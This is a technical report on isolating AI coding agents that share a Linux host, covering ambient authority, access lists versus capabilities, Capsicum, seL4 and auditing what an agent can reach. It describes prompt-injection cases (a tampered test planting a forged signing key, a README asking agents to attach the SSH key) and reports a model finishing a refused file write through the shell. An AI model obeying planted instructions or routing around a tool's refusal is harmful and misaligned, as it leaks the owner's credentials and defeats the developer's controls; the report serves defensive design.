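# Isolating AI agents that share a host machine: capabilities, mount tables and operating-system sandboxes

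## What an agent can do on a machine before anyone restricts it

An AI agent is a trained model joined to ordinary software that lets it run commands, open files and call services over a network. Developers often run several agents on one computer. Isolating them means limiting what each one can reach, so that a fault or an attack in one does not spread to the rest of the machine, its owner's accounts elsewhere or the other agents. Most of the methods come from operating systems, whose designers have had to plan for untrustworthy programs since at least the early 1970s. Without these methods, an agent can do much more than its task requires.

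### Processes, the kernel and accounts

A *process* is a running program. Harvard CS 61's *Kernel*, a page of course notes, compares the program to a recipe and the process to the cake. The *kernel* is the software that has full control over the hardware. It divides processor time and memory among the processes and keeps a crash or an endless loop in one process from bringing down the others.

The processor enforces this difference in rank. Ordinary code runs in *user mode*, where a process cannot even send a request to a disk, as Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019) explain in the textbook chapter *Mechanism*. To read a file, the process has to make a *system call*, a special instruction that switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an entry point that the kernel set when the machine started. The kernel then either does the work or returns an error. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)*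 describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. System calls matter for isolation because a process has to make one to open a file, connect to a network or stop another process.

Whether the kernel grants a process's request depends mostly on the *user account* the process runs under. Every process carries numeric user and group IDs, and when it tries to access a file, Linux compares them with the file's owner and permissions. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* states that a new process gets copies of its parent's IDs. These IDs also determine which other processes it may signal, including with the signal to quit. The root account, or "superuser", bypasses the permission checks.

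A *namespace* gives a group of processes its own view of a resource that all processes on the machine would otherwise share. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for mount points (which file systems appear at which paths), process IDs and network devices. Containers rely on namespaces, but a process started in the ordinary way stays in its parent's namespaces. Two programs that one person launches from two terminals therefore have the same view of files, processes and the network.

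### How the agent acts

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent: a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model on its own only turns text into more text. Everything else falls to the *harness*, the ordinary software around it, which works like this:

1. The harness assembles a list of messages: standing instructions (the "system prompt"), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request.
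2. It sends the list to the model. The model's reply may contain a *tool call*, which is the name of a tool and its arguments, for example the shell tool with the command `pytest tests/auth`.
3. The harness parses the call, executes it on the machine and collects the output.
4. It appends the output to the list and returns to step 2, until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its limit.

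A *learned agent*, or "agent" for short, is a model together with its harness. The *host* is the machine whose kernel, files and devices the agents share.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) sorts a coding agent's tools by effect into reading, writing and executing. Executing is by far the broadest, since an unrestricted shell command can also read secrets, reach the network, rewrite the project's history or install software. Commands can also start code that the model never read. When an agent runs a test suite, the test program loads and runs whatever modules the project contains, and a package may run its own script during installation.

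### The example host

For example, two agents might share a Linux machine with one user account, `dev`. Agent A works in `/srv/a/repo` and agent B in `/srv/b/repo`. Both install packages through a shared cache at `/var/cache/pkg`. The developer's SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines as the developer, is in `/home/dev/.ssh`. The account `dev` owns all of these directories. Each agent edits code, runs tests and installs packages. The developer started them by opening two terminals and typing the name of the harness in each.

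Both harnesses now carry the IDs of `dev`, and so does every command they start. For agent A that has the following results.

| On the host | What A's task needs | What A can do as `dev` |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv/a/repo` | read and write | read, change, delete |
| `/srv/b/repo` | nothing | read, change, delete |
| `/var/cache/pkg` | read, add packages | also replace a package that B will install later |
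| `/home/dev/.ssh` | nothing | read the key and send it to another machine |
| B's processes | nothing | stop them, or read their environment variables |

(Environment variables are settings that a process receives when it starts. Developers often put passwords and service keys there.)

Agent A can read the SSH key because of the account it runs under, even though nobody decided to give it the key. This kind of power is called *ambient authority*, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper's example is the Unix call `open()`. A program passes a file name without a credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on who is calling.

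*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) applies the term to both credentials and permissions that the environment makes available automatically. On a developer's machine, for example, a service key in an environment variable gives the agent access to a service outside the host. The broad access on the example host is not unusual. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most current agents receive a tool's full set of permissions, such as read and write access to the entire file system, when access to a few project files would be enough.

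*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes the agent as running "in effect at ring 0", the processor mode in which the kernel runs. The paper means that no boundary exists inside the account, so the user's request, a downloaded file and the output of a test all lead to actions with the same power. Agent A is still an unprivileged process, and the kernel will stop it from loading a driver or reading a file that only root may read. This protection is of limited value on a personal machine, because the operating system's files are replaceable and the things worth stealing or destroying mostly belong to `dev`.

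Programs have run with ambient authority for decades, which is tolerable for a text editor because its behavior is fixed in code and the user picks the files. In a learned agent, the model picks the files as it runs, partly based on text written by strangers. But *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security in AI-driven programming, warns that overly tight permissions can keep an agent from finishing tasks that need different tools at different times.

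### Three meanings of "capability"

The literature on this subject uses one word for three unrelated things, sometimes on the same page.

The oldest use of "capability" comes from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in the glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. Because the ticket both identifies the object and grants the right to use it, a program without a ticket for the SSH key has no way to request the key. From here on, this report uses the word only in this sense.

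Linux uses the word "capability" differently, for one of the separate units into which its kernel has split the power of root since version 2.2 (Linux man-pages, *capabilities(7)*). `CAP_CHOWN`, for instance, lets a process change the owner of any file on the system. "Linux privilege flag" is a safer name for these units. Miller and his co-authors point out that the set of flags is fixed and that a flag cannot express authority over one particular file. Dropping all the flags would leave every row of the table above unchanged, because agent A runs as an ordinary user and normally holds none. The name can make this easy to miss, since container software commonly offers an option to "drop all capabilities", which sounds like the restriction A needs.

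In everyday use, "capability" means a skill or a function, as when Pirch and colleagues write of agents "extending their capabilities" through tools. A model may have the skill to write a network scanner but hold no capability for network access, or the reverse. Using "skill" for the everyday sense avoids confusing the two.

### Four cases that isolation has to cover

The simplest way for an agent to do damage is by mistake. Suppose agent A writes a clean-up script containing `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, but `BUILD_DIR` isn't set on this machine. The shell expands the command to `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything `dev` has permission to delete, including both repositories, the package cache and the SSH key. Linux itself survives because the kernel protects the system from faulty processes, but it doesn't protect `dev`'s files from processes running as `dev`.

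In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The attacker doesn't need access to the machine. Older injection attacks, such as those on databases, exploit a flaw in a program's logic that a programmer can repair. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, prompt injection instead exploits the model's inability to tell the user's instructions from instructions inside the data. The agent's loop makes this easy because it puts the user's request and the output of every tool in one list of messages.

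Bouras and colleagues give an example that could apply to agent A. A developer asks the agent to fix some failing tests in a login module. An outside contributor has tampered with one test file so that it prints an official-looking notice saying that a signing key has changed and that the new value must go into `src/auth/keys.py` to restore the build. The attacker chose that value and can forge logins once the agent commits it. The same trick works through a README, a comment in the source code, or an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` that the harness loads automatically. Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In their trials, the planted action succeeded in 33 to 47 of 75 runs per set-up when the agents had ambient authority or worked under a single shared policy. Isolation limits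 the damage from an injection to what the agent can legitimately access, but that damage can still be serious. In this example, the key file is inside `/srv/a/repo`, where A needs to write, so confining A to its own directory would not have prevented the attack.

An agent may also take a forbidden shortcut because it is the quickest way to finish, with no attacker or misreading involved. Suppose a test in A's project fails because of a bug in a library that B is editing. The developer has told A to leave B's repository alone, but a two-line change there would make the test pass. A milder version of this already happens in practice. Li and colleagues saw a model complete a write through the shell in four of five runs after the file tool had refused it. The barrier failed in those runs, but it is unclear from them whether the model "knew" it was crossing one. This makes little difference to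 whoever designs the barrier, because an agent with a task to finish will try one route after another, whereas a mistake hits a weak point only by chance.

The last case is interference between agents. A can stop B's test run, read B's service keys from its environment, or save an old version of a file over B's newer one (few file tools check for this, though models usually reread the file first). The worst interference is through the shared cache. If an injection leads A to replace a package in `/var/cache/pkg`, B may install and run the attacker's code without having read any malicious text. Interference can begin as a mistake, an injection or a shortcut, but it is a separate case because it needs a different defense. One strong sandbox around both agents would protect the host in all the other cases, but it would not protect B from A.

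### Why a rule in the prompt is not enough

The easiest response to all this is to add a sentence to the system prompt: "Work only in `/srv/a/repo` and do not open files anywhere else." *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) provides a test for whether such a measure counts as protection. It reports the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that one of the users would be malicious and able to write and run any program. That assumption is also reasonable for a host whose agents can run any shell command.

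Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every access by any program to any data, device or other program. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism that checks it, the check is worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
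- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

The sentence in the prompt fails each of them. It is not tamper-proof, because it sits in the same list of messages as the README and the test output, and later text can override it. Pirch and colleagues note the same weakness in the security guidance that agent frameworks keep in text files, because only the model applies it. If the developer puts the rule in `AGENTS.md` inside the repository, A can also edit it with its ordinary write tool.

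The model may fail to follow a rule in its prompt. A more basic problem is that the rule can only influence what the model chooses, and much of what happens on the host involves no choice by the model. When agent A runs the test suite and a test opens `/home/dev/.ssh`, the test process makes the system call directly to the kernel, and the rule in the prompt can't stop it.

The rule's effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify by reading it. Even if the agent obeys the rule in a long run of trials, the trials can at best estimate how often it will fail. Anderson's panel likewise held that a system could not be called secure just because a "tiger team", a group of experts who tried to break into systems to test them, had found no way in.

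Developers now train models to rank the system prompt above anything that arrives through a tool, and this helps. Li and colleagues rate such training as partly meeting their requirement that a defence be hard to bypass, but as meeting neither of their other two requirements. Bouras and colleagues accept that it reduces attacks, but note that the model is still making a probabilistic judgement about which text is an instruction. A rule in the prompt shouldn't count as isolation, but it is still worth writing because an agent that knows its workspace will stray from it less often.

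Moving the check out of the model and into the harness fixes the tampering problem, provided the agent cannot write to the harness's files. It does not guarantee that every access goes through the check, as the write through the shell shows. The file tool and the shell have separate code in the harness, but both end in system calls, so the kernel is the natural place for a check that must cover everything. But the Linux kernel falls short of Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse. The panel rejected GCOS III, an operating system of the time, partly because 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse, and Linux runs to tens of millions of lines. Li and colleagues nevertheless credit host sandboxes with all three properties, but they ask only whether someone can check the *policy* in advance. Anderson wanted assurance that the mechanism behind the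 policy works correctly in every case. Linux lacks that assurance, though the much smaller seL4 kernel has it.

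## Choosing between access lists and capabilities

A reference monitor needs a record of who may do what. Designers can keep that record with each resource, as Linux does with file permissions, or with each program that uses the resources. On the example host, this choice affects whether the developer can give agent A only part of `dev`'s authority, and whether someone can misuse A's authority by planting a path in a README.

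### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes both arrangements with a single table, the *access matrix*. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, each column is a resource, and each cell lists what that subject may do to that resource. Designers originally added protection to stop users from harming each other, but Lampson pointed out that the same reasons apply between programs, which includes two agents running under one account.

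The developer of the example host would probably want this matrix:

| | `/srv/a/repo` | `/srv/b/repo` | `/var/cache/pkg` | `/home/dev/.ssh` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | read, write | – | read, add | – |
| Agent B | – | read, write | read, add | – |
| Developer | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |

A column of the matrix is an *access control list*. The list for `/home/dev/.ssh` has one entry, the developer's, and the system stores it with the directory. A row is a *capability list*. Agent A's list has two entries, and the system stores it with A.

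Linux can't currently store this matrix for the host, because Linux file permissions refer to accounts and all three subjects run as `dev`. The three rows merge into one that contains every permission in any of them, which is how A got access to the SSH key. The developer can fix this by creating the accounts `agent-a` and `agent-b`, which requires root access once.

However, this fix only limits authority for each agent as a whole. When A runs its tests, the test process has all of `agent-a`'s authority, even though it may load code that nobody has reviewed. Giving every test run its own account would mean updating the lists each time. Miller and colleagues see this as a general weakness of access control lists. A list has to name its subjects, so administrators keep the subjects few and stable, and in practice a subject is usually a person's account. In a capability system, every running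 process can be a separate subject because no resource has to keep a list of subjects.

The two arrangements also differ in who can change the matrix. In Lampson's version, a subject can copy a right to another subject only if the right has a *copy flag*. Withholding the flag keeps an untested program from giving away a right it receives. Most access-list systems instead let a file's owner edit the file's whole list, so agent A could open its repository to every account on the machine with one `chmod` command. A process in a capability system manages only the capabilities it holds.

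The last difference is in how programs name files. With access lists, a program asks for a file by a name that everyone shares, and the system separately checks whether the caller may have it. A capability both identifies the file and grants access to it. An incident from the late 1970s shows what can go wrong when naming and permission are separate.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

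Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes what happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was in a directory called SYSX and recorded statistics about its use in a file there, `(SYSX)STAT`. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing records, `(SYSX)BILL`, were in the same directory. The records were lost as follows:

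1. A user ran the compiler and typed `(SYSX)BILL` as the name of the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed this name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a license for SYSX and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

The compiler used its own right to write to `(SYSX)BILL` at the request of a user who had no such right. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) formally defines such a *confused deputy*. Let Priv(p) be the set of pairs (o, r) such that p may perform operation o on resource r. A deputy D is confused by a user U if (o, r) is in Priv(D) but not in Priv(U), and D performs o on r as a consequence of a request from U.

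Hardy explains why the compiler could not solve the problem with a simple check of the file name. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some had legitimate access to SYSX. A check for `(SYSX)BILL` alone would miss the other sensitive files there, and someone would have to update it whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. This would have stopped the user's request, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting. When Hardy last wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

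With capabilities, the same job looks like this:

1. The staff install the compiler with a capability to write to the statistics file.
2. The user runs the compiler and hands it a capability to write to the debugging file.
3. The compiler writes statistics through the first capability and debugging output through the second.

The attack now fails before the compiler does anything. To send the output to the billing file, the user would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, but the user doesn't have one and typing the filename `(SYSX)BILL` only produces text.

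This compiler also has no access to the billing file, but its safety comes from receiving a file's name and the authority to use it together. In a simplified version told by Miller and colleagues, the compiler does have a capability for the billing file, because it writes the bills. The attack still fails, because the compiler uses that capability only for bills and the user cannot supply another one for the same file. The attack would succeed again if the compiler accepted a file name from the user and tried every capability it held until one worked.

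### The same trick with agent A

Suppose the README in A's repository contains an instruction for agents to attach `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the developer's private key, to every bug report. If agents name files by path, A passes the path to its file tool, the harness calls `open()`, and Linux opens the file because the harness runs as `dev`. Whoever wrote the README corresponds to the Tymshare user, and A to the compiler.

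Now suppose A's tools hold capabilities for `/srv/a/repo` and the package cache and have no other way to open files. The README may still lead the model to ask for the key, but the harness has no capability that covers the key's path, and no text in the README can create one. The same restriction has to apply to the shell tool, or A could run `cat` on the key file.

The protection is weaker inside the repository. A capability for a directory covers everything beneath it, so A still chooses individual files by name. This allows attacks like the forged signing key in the tampered test, where A is a confused deputy within a single capability. The developer could limit A's write access to `tests/auth` while it fixes the login tests, but A then couldn't fix the bug if it were in `src/auth`.

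The programmer of Hardy's compiler decided in advance which capability to use for which purpose, but a learned agent's model chooses as it runs. If A can read a private file and also post to a public bug tracker, an injection might get it to read the file and then post its contents, and the system would allow both steps. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a deputy has to keep track of what each authority is for, and nobody can yet guarantee that a model will do so.

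Gallo proposes tying each action to the request that caused it. Every step i has a set of permitted operations Cᵢ, and the next step may keep or shrink that set but never enlarge it (Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ). The last step therefore cannot do anything that the original request did not allow (Cₙ ⊆ C₀). This would stop A from using authority left over from yesterday's deployment while fixing today's bug. It would probably not stop the forged signing key, because the developer's request to fix the login module already allowed A to edit the repository. Gallo also does not explain how a system would prove which request caused a step, which is hard when a model reads the developer's request and the attacker's text together.

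### From a 1966 proposal to working systems

Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, credits the term "capability" to Dennis and Van Horn, who introduced it in 1966. In their design, the system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. A program refers to a resource by its position in the list, such as "entry 3", so it has no way to ask for something that isn't on the list. A program can also start another computation and grant it some of its own entries, for example to test a faulty program without risking the user's other files.

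Hardy's company, Key Logic, built the KeyKOS operating system on this idea. KeyKOS has directories and other familiar facilities, but programs reach all of them through capabilities. The designers had worried that capabilities would take up most of the storage. Hardy, describing his own company's product, reports that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms for naming and security. Shapiro and others followed with EROS, described in a 1999 paper as a fast capability system. A year later, Shapiro and Weber published a verification of how it confines programs. The seL4 kernel also uses capabilities, and its developers have gone much further in proving that the code is correct.

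Unix wasn't designed around capabilities, but its *file descriptors* come close. When a process opens a file, Linux checks the permissions and returns a small number, such as 4, that refers to an entry in a table the kernel keeps for that process. The process then reads and writes through the number, and Linux doesn't check the file's permissions again. A process can't gain access by making up a number, because a number only works if the kernel has filled in that entry. Processes can pass descriptors to their children, or to other processes through a Unix socket, a local communication channel.

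A file descriptor is still only a partial capability. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) notes that it carries very broad rights. Even a descriptor opened only for reading lets a process change the file's permissions with `fchmod`, if the process's account owns the file. Miller and colleagues add that access lists control the sockets through which processes exchange descriptors, so the lists partly determine where descriptors can spread. The biggest gap is that holding descriptors doesn't remove a process's ambient authority, so agent A could receive one carefully chosen descriptor and still call `open()` on the SSH key.

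### How a program gets a capability

Systems like KeyKOS and EROS follow the *object-capability model*, in which a capability is a reference to an object and a program can act on an object only through such a reference. There are four ways to get one:

- **Initial conditions.** The program holds the reference when the system starts. On the example host, the developer's launcher might start with references to both repositories and the cache.
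- **Parenthood.** A program that creates an object receives the first reference to it. If A creates a scratch directory, only A can reach it until A shares it.
- **Endowment.** A program that creates another program can give it some of its own references. The launcher gives A the reference to `/srv/a/repo` and keeps the one to `/srv/b/repo`.
- **Introduction.** A program that holds references to two objects can send one of them a reference to the other. A could give B access to a log file, but only if A can reach both the log file and B.

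Looking something up by a global name does not yield a reference, and neither does guessing. The developer can therefore draw the references that exist at the start and work out where they could spread. If no chain of references connects A to B, neither can ever pass anything to the other.

The holder of a capability can weaken it before passing it on, which is called *attenuation*. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) states the principle that a holder should be able to derive a weaker capability but never a stronger one. For example, agent A could give its test process a read-only version of its repository capability. Anything the test process starts could then at most read the repository, even if A can write to it.

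Tallam applies the same principle to chains of agents and calculates an agent's authority as the intersection of the permissions along its chain. Suppose the developer can read, write and publish a repository, agent A can read and write it, and A's helper can read and publish it. When the helper works for A, it can only read the repository, because A cannot publish and the helper cannot write. Attenuation limits what the helper can do if it is misled, without making it harder to mislead.

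### Three objections to capabilities

Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in how permissions change, even when both store the same matrix of permissions at a given moment. Some researchers have held that this shared matrix makes the two equivalent. Suppose an access-list system and a capability system have identical matrices, and A starts a test process. With access lists, the process gets every permission `agent-a` has, while with capabilities it gets a new row containing whatever permissions A chooses to put there.

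Another objection is that nobody can take a capability back. This is literally true in many designs, but Redell described a way around it in 1974. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are programs, and Alice gives Bob temporary access to Carol. Instead of a reference to Carol, Bob gets a reference to a forwarder, which passes his messages to Carol. Alice keeps a second reference that can switch the forwarder off. Switching it off also ends access for anyone Bob has shared it with, because they use the same forwarder.

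Alice has to set up the forwarder before granting access, and switching it off can't erase what Bob has already read. An ordinary Linux file descriptor has no such switch, so the developer would need a helper process that reads the file for the agent and can later refuse. Access lists have a similar weakness on Linux. Removing A from a file's list stops A from opening the file again, but A can keep using a descriptor it already has. A later section covers grants that expire during a task.

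The most serious objection is that capabilities can't confine a program, because a program that holds one can give it to anyone. Boebert made an influential version of this argument in 1984, using a system with a low and a high level of secrecy. High-level programs may read low-level data but must not write there, since that could leak secrets. Boebert's attack went like this:

1. Alice, a low-level program, has a capability to write to a low-level memory segment. It stores a copy of that capability in the segment itself.
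2. Bob, a high-level program, is allowed to read the segment and finds the capability there.
3. Bob uses it to copy secrets from the high level into the segment, where Alice can read them.

The attack relies on Alice being able to store a capability as if it were ordinary data. KeyKOS, EROS and most other capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so they can let Bob read the segment's data without letting him obtain capabilities from it. Miller and colleagues conclude that such systems can confine programs, and cite formal results that support this.

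Their answer doesn't cover everything on the example host. In some designs a capability is just a secret string of bits, and Boebert's attack can work there unless the designers add further protection. A service key in an environment variable has the same problem. If agent A can read the key, it can paste it into a commit or a message to B, and the kernel can't distinguish it from other text. If A is confined but can send messages to B, it may also be able to persuade B to do the work without either agent sharing a capability.

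*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, explains why researchers had "proven" that capabilities could not do these things. The proofs covered only who holds which reference, not what programs such as forwarders can do with the references they hold. USENIX Security, a leading conference, rejected the paper by Miller and colleagues, according to Miller's *Notice of New Thread* (2003). In 2015 Jerry Leichter complained on the Cryptography mailing list that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. His complaint is partly fair, since someone has to build the forwarder and remember to use it. But a forwarder is an ordinary program that follows the model's existing rules, so the model doesn't have to change.

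### The case for access lists

Access lists make it easy to find out who can use a resource. To learn which accounts can read the SSH key, the developer checks the permissions on the file and the directories above it, remembering that root can bypass them. In a capability system, the developer would have to search every program's capabilities and every place a program might have stored one, then follow any forwarders.

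A capability list directly shows what agent A can reach, while finding this out from access lists requires searching the whole file system. Someone isolating an agent will probably ask this question more often, but the SSH key is valuable enough that it is worth also asking which agents can reach it.

A stronger argument for access lists is that existing software, such as Git, pytest, compilers and package managers, opens files by path, and coding agents have learned to use these tools. Access lists also suit the way people think about permissions. An administrator knows who a developer is and can decide what that person should have access to, which is harder to do for a process that may exist for half a second.

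The developer of the example host can use both. Separate accounts for A and B would protect the SSH key and each agent's repository through ordinary permissions, if the developer also changes who owns the files and who can read them. For narrower jobs, such as unpacking a downloaded file, the developer could give a program only the descriptors it needs. This restricts the program only if something also stops it from opening other files.

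### How Capsicum removes ambient authority

Capsicum does this on FreeBSD, a Unix system separate from Linux. Hardy had warned that systems combining capabilities with traditional access control sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Capsicum also combines the two, but it lets a process give up its ambient authority.

Suppose the example host ran FreeBSD and agent A needed to unpack an archive from the internet into `/srv/a/repo/vendor`. An unpacking program that uses Capsicum would work like this:

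1. It starts with the normal authority of its account and opens the archive and the `vendor` directory, which gives it two file descriptors.
2. It restricts each descriptor with `cap_rights_limit()`. The archive's descriptor now only allows reading, and the directory's only allows what is needed to create and write files. FreeBSD lets a process reduce these rights but never expand them.
3. It calls `cap_enter()`, which puts it into *capability mode*. According to FreeBSD's *CAPSICUM(4)*, a process can't leave this mode, and its future children start in it too.
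4. It unpacks the archive, opening each new file with `openat()`, which takes a directory descriptor and a path relative to that directory.
5. If it needs anything else, it has to ask a process outside the sandbox, which can send it another descriptor through a socket.

The archive might contain a file named `../../../../home/dev/.ssh/authorized_keys`. Writing to that location could let an attacker log in as the developer. An unpacker with ambient authority might follow the path, but in capability mode `openat()` cannot open anything outside the `vendor` directory. The original version of Capsicum rejected every path containing `..`, because Watson and colleagues had found that two cooperating sandboxes could escape a less strict check by rearranging directories during a lookup.

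Capability mode also stops a process from reaching things by other shared names, including process IDs and network addresses. A process in this mode can query or change only about 60 of FreeBSD's more than 15,000 system settings. The kernel enforces the file rules in the function that handles all path lookups, so developers are less likely to leave a route to a file unchecked than if every system call had its own check.

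Watson and colleagues tested Capsicum on real programs. They put tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, into capability mode by adding two lines of code. It could still read the user's key presses until they also restricted the terminal's descriptor. It could no longer look up internet names, because the lookup code tried to open a configuration file after the program had entered capability mode. For the compression tool gzip, they moved the risky code into a separate process, which took 409 lines and added a constant 2.4 milliseconds to each run. The Chromium browser needed about 100 lines, compared with more than 22,000 for its Windows sandbox, but its developers had already split it into separate processes.

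A program has to know what it needs before it enters capability mode, or have a helper that can fetch things later. Capability mode therefore suits an unpacker much better than a whole coding agent, which discovers what it needs as it works and runs tools that open files by path. FreeBSD's *CAP_ENTER(2)* warns that a process keeps its memory contents when it enters the mode, so a harness that loaded a service key before entering the mode would still have it. Linux has no built-in Capsicum, but Landlock, covered in a later section, also lets a process restrict its own access to files.

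### What seL4's proofs establish

Capsicum's protection depends on the FreeBSD kernel, which is too large for anyone to verify completely. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which provides only a few basic services, such as memory protection and communication between programs, and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary processes. This makes it small enough to verify with a mathematical proof, which its developers check by computer.

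Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's C code always follows its specification, a property called *functional correctness*. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level assembly code worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, removing the need to trust the compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, functional correctness also rules out whole classes of common programming errors, including buffer overflows.

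A kernel could follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification allowed the wrong things. seL4's developers therefore also proved the security properties of integrity, availability and confidentiality. Integrity means that a program can't change data without a capability that allows it, and confidentiality means that it can't learn data without authorization. Further proofs cover whether the system correctly sets up the capabilities its designer specified. The proofs apply only to certain configurations of the kernel, and not all of those have every proof.

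The proofs still rest on assumptions about the hardware, the code that starts the machine, the remaining assembly code and *direct memory access*, which lets a device such as a network card read or write memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could use this access to bypass the kernel's protection, so seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* requires developers to verify such drivers or put a verified component in front of them. The confidentiality proof covers only the ways of passing information that appear in its model of the hardware, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long operations take.

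Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* cautions that a formal proof establishes exactly what its authors stated, which may differ from what they wanted. If the example host were built on seL4, the developer could rely on the proofs that an agent without a capability for the SSH key can't read it directly. The developer would still have to decide which capabilities to hand out, and agent A could still write a forged signing key into a file it is allowed to edit.

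seL4 also doesn't run Linux programs such as pytest directly. The developer could run Linux in a virtual machine on top of it, and seL4 would then protect whatever is outside that machine. But if both agents ran in the same virtual machine under the account `dev`, A could still delete B's repository.

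## Listing what each agent can reach

Before deciding what authority to hand to agent A, the developer needs to know what A can use already. The way to find out is an inventory built from *resource listings*, which are enumerations of what exists or is on offer, such as open files, running processes or tools. The inventory records four things about each resource:

- *Needed*: A cannot finish its task without the resource.
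- *Listed*: the resource appears in some listing that A can obtain.
- *Reachable*: if A tried to use the resource, some route would work.
- *Permitted*: the developer's rules allow A to use it, whether or not anything enforces them. The access matrix that the developer wanted for the host is a set of such rules.

### From open files to credentials

Suppose A's harness is process 4120. Most of what the developer wants to know about it is in `/proc`, a directory whose contents the kernel generates from its own records. The developer should check both the harness and a command that A has started through its shell tool, because the two may have access to different things.

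Open file descriptors come first, because they keep working even if the permissions on the file change. The command `ls -l /proc/4120/fd` prints one numbered entry per descriptor, with a link to the open file. A socket appears only as an identifier such as `socket:[2248868]`, and the developer has to look up that number under `/proc/net`. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_fd(5)* gives an example in which the unprivileged account `nobody` runs `cat` on a pipe that belongs to another user. `cat` can read the pipe through the descriptor it inherited, but Linux refuses when it tries to open the same pipe by name. Some harnesses pass descriptors on deliberately. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs each agent as an ordinary Unix process and gives every shell command three extra descriptors for the agent's input, output and errors. Other harnesses may leak descriptors by accident, and only this listing would show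 the leak.

The file `/proc/4120/mountinfo` contains A's mount table, whose fields the next section explains. It lists the file systems A sees, but not the files they hide. Once a file system is mounted at a path, that path leads to it instead of to the files that were there before.

`ps -ef` lists processes, including B's. An administrator can hide other accounts' processes by mounting `/proc` with the option `hidepid=2`, but this would not hide B's processes from A on the example host, because both run as `dev`. Even with separate accounts, the Linux man-pages' *proc(5)* warns that a program can still use `kill -0` to check whether a hidden process's number is in use.

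To see the environment variables, the developer runs `tr '\000' '\n' < /proc/4120/environ`. Suppose the output includes `DEPLOY_TOKEN`, a key for publishing the company's website, which a login script sets in every terminal. Every command that A starts gets a copy. The file shows the environment as it was when the process started, so a key that the harness loaded later from a settings file would not appear in it.

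`ss -xlp` lists the local sockets on which programs accept requests. The two that matter here belong to the SSH key agent and Docker. The SSH key agent is a program that keeps the developer's private key in memory and signs login requests with it. Docker starts containers and runs as root, and the developer has allowed `dev` to use it.

For the network, `ip route` shows where the machine can send packets. A single line beginning with `default` covers the whole internet, so the listing can be short even when A can reach a great deal. It omits firewall rules and doesn't show which services would answer.

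No single command lists every credential an agent can reach. The developer has to search key files, Git and package manager settings, and environment variables. `ssh-add -l` lists the keys loaded in the SSH key agent. The inventory should record what each credential gives access to, because most of what a stolen token can reach is on other machines.

### What a tool server announces

Many harnesses get additional tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs called servers. Suppose A's harness is connected to a server for the company's issue tracker. Before handling the user's request, the harness sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema for its arguments. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness sends the server a `tools/call` request with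 the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool.

The Model Context Protocol has a parallel pair of requests for data. `resources/list` returns the addresses of resources such as files and database schemas, and `resources/read` fetches the contents at one of those addresses. A server can also publish a template, which is an address with blanks to fill in, so one line in a listing may represent thousands of files.

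The tracker's server lists `search_issues`, `delete_issue` and `export_users`, but this list may be incomplete, out of date or misleading. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may tailor its list to the credentials sent with the request, so the developer should ask with A's credentials, not an administrator's. A tool's result can also link to a resource that `resources/list` never mentions. The harness may be working from an old copy of the list, because a July revision of the standard lets clients reuse earlier answers until they expire (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server's author writes the list and can label a tool as harmless, but the standard requires clients to distrust such labels unless they trust the server.

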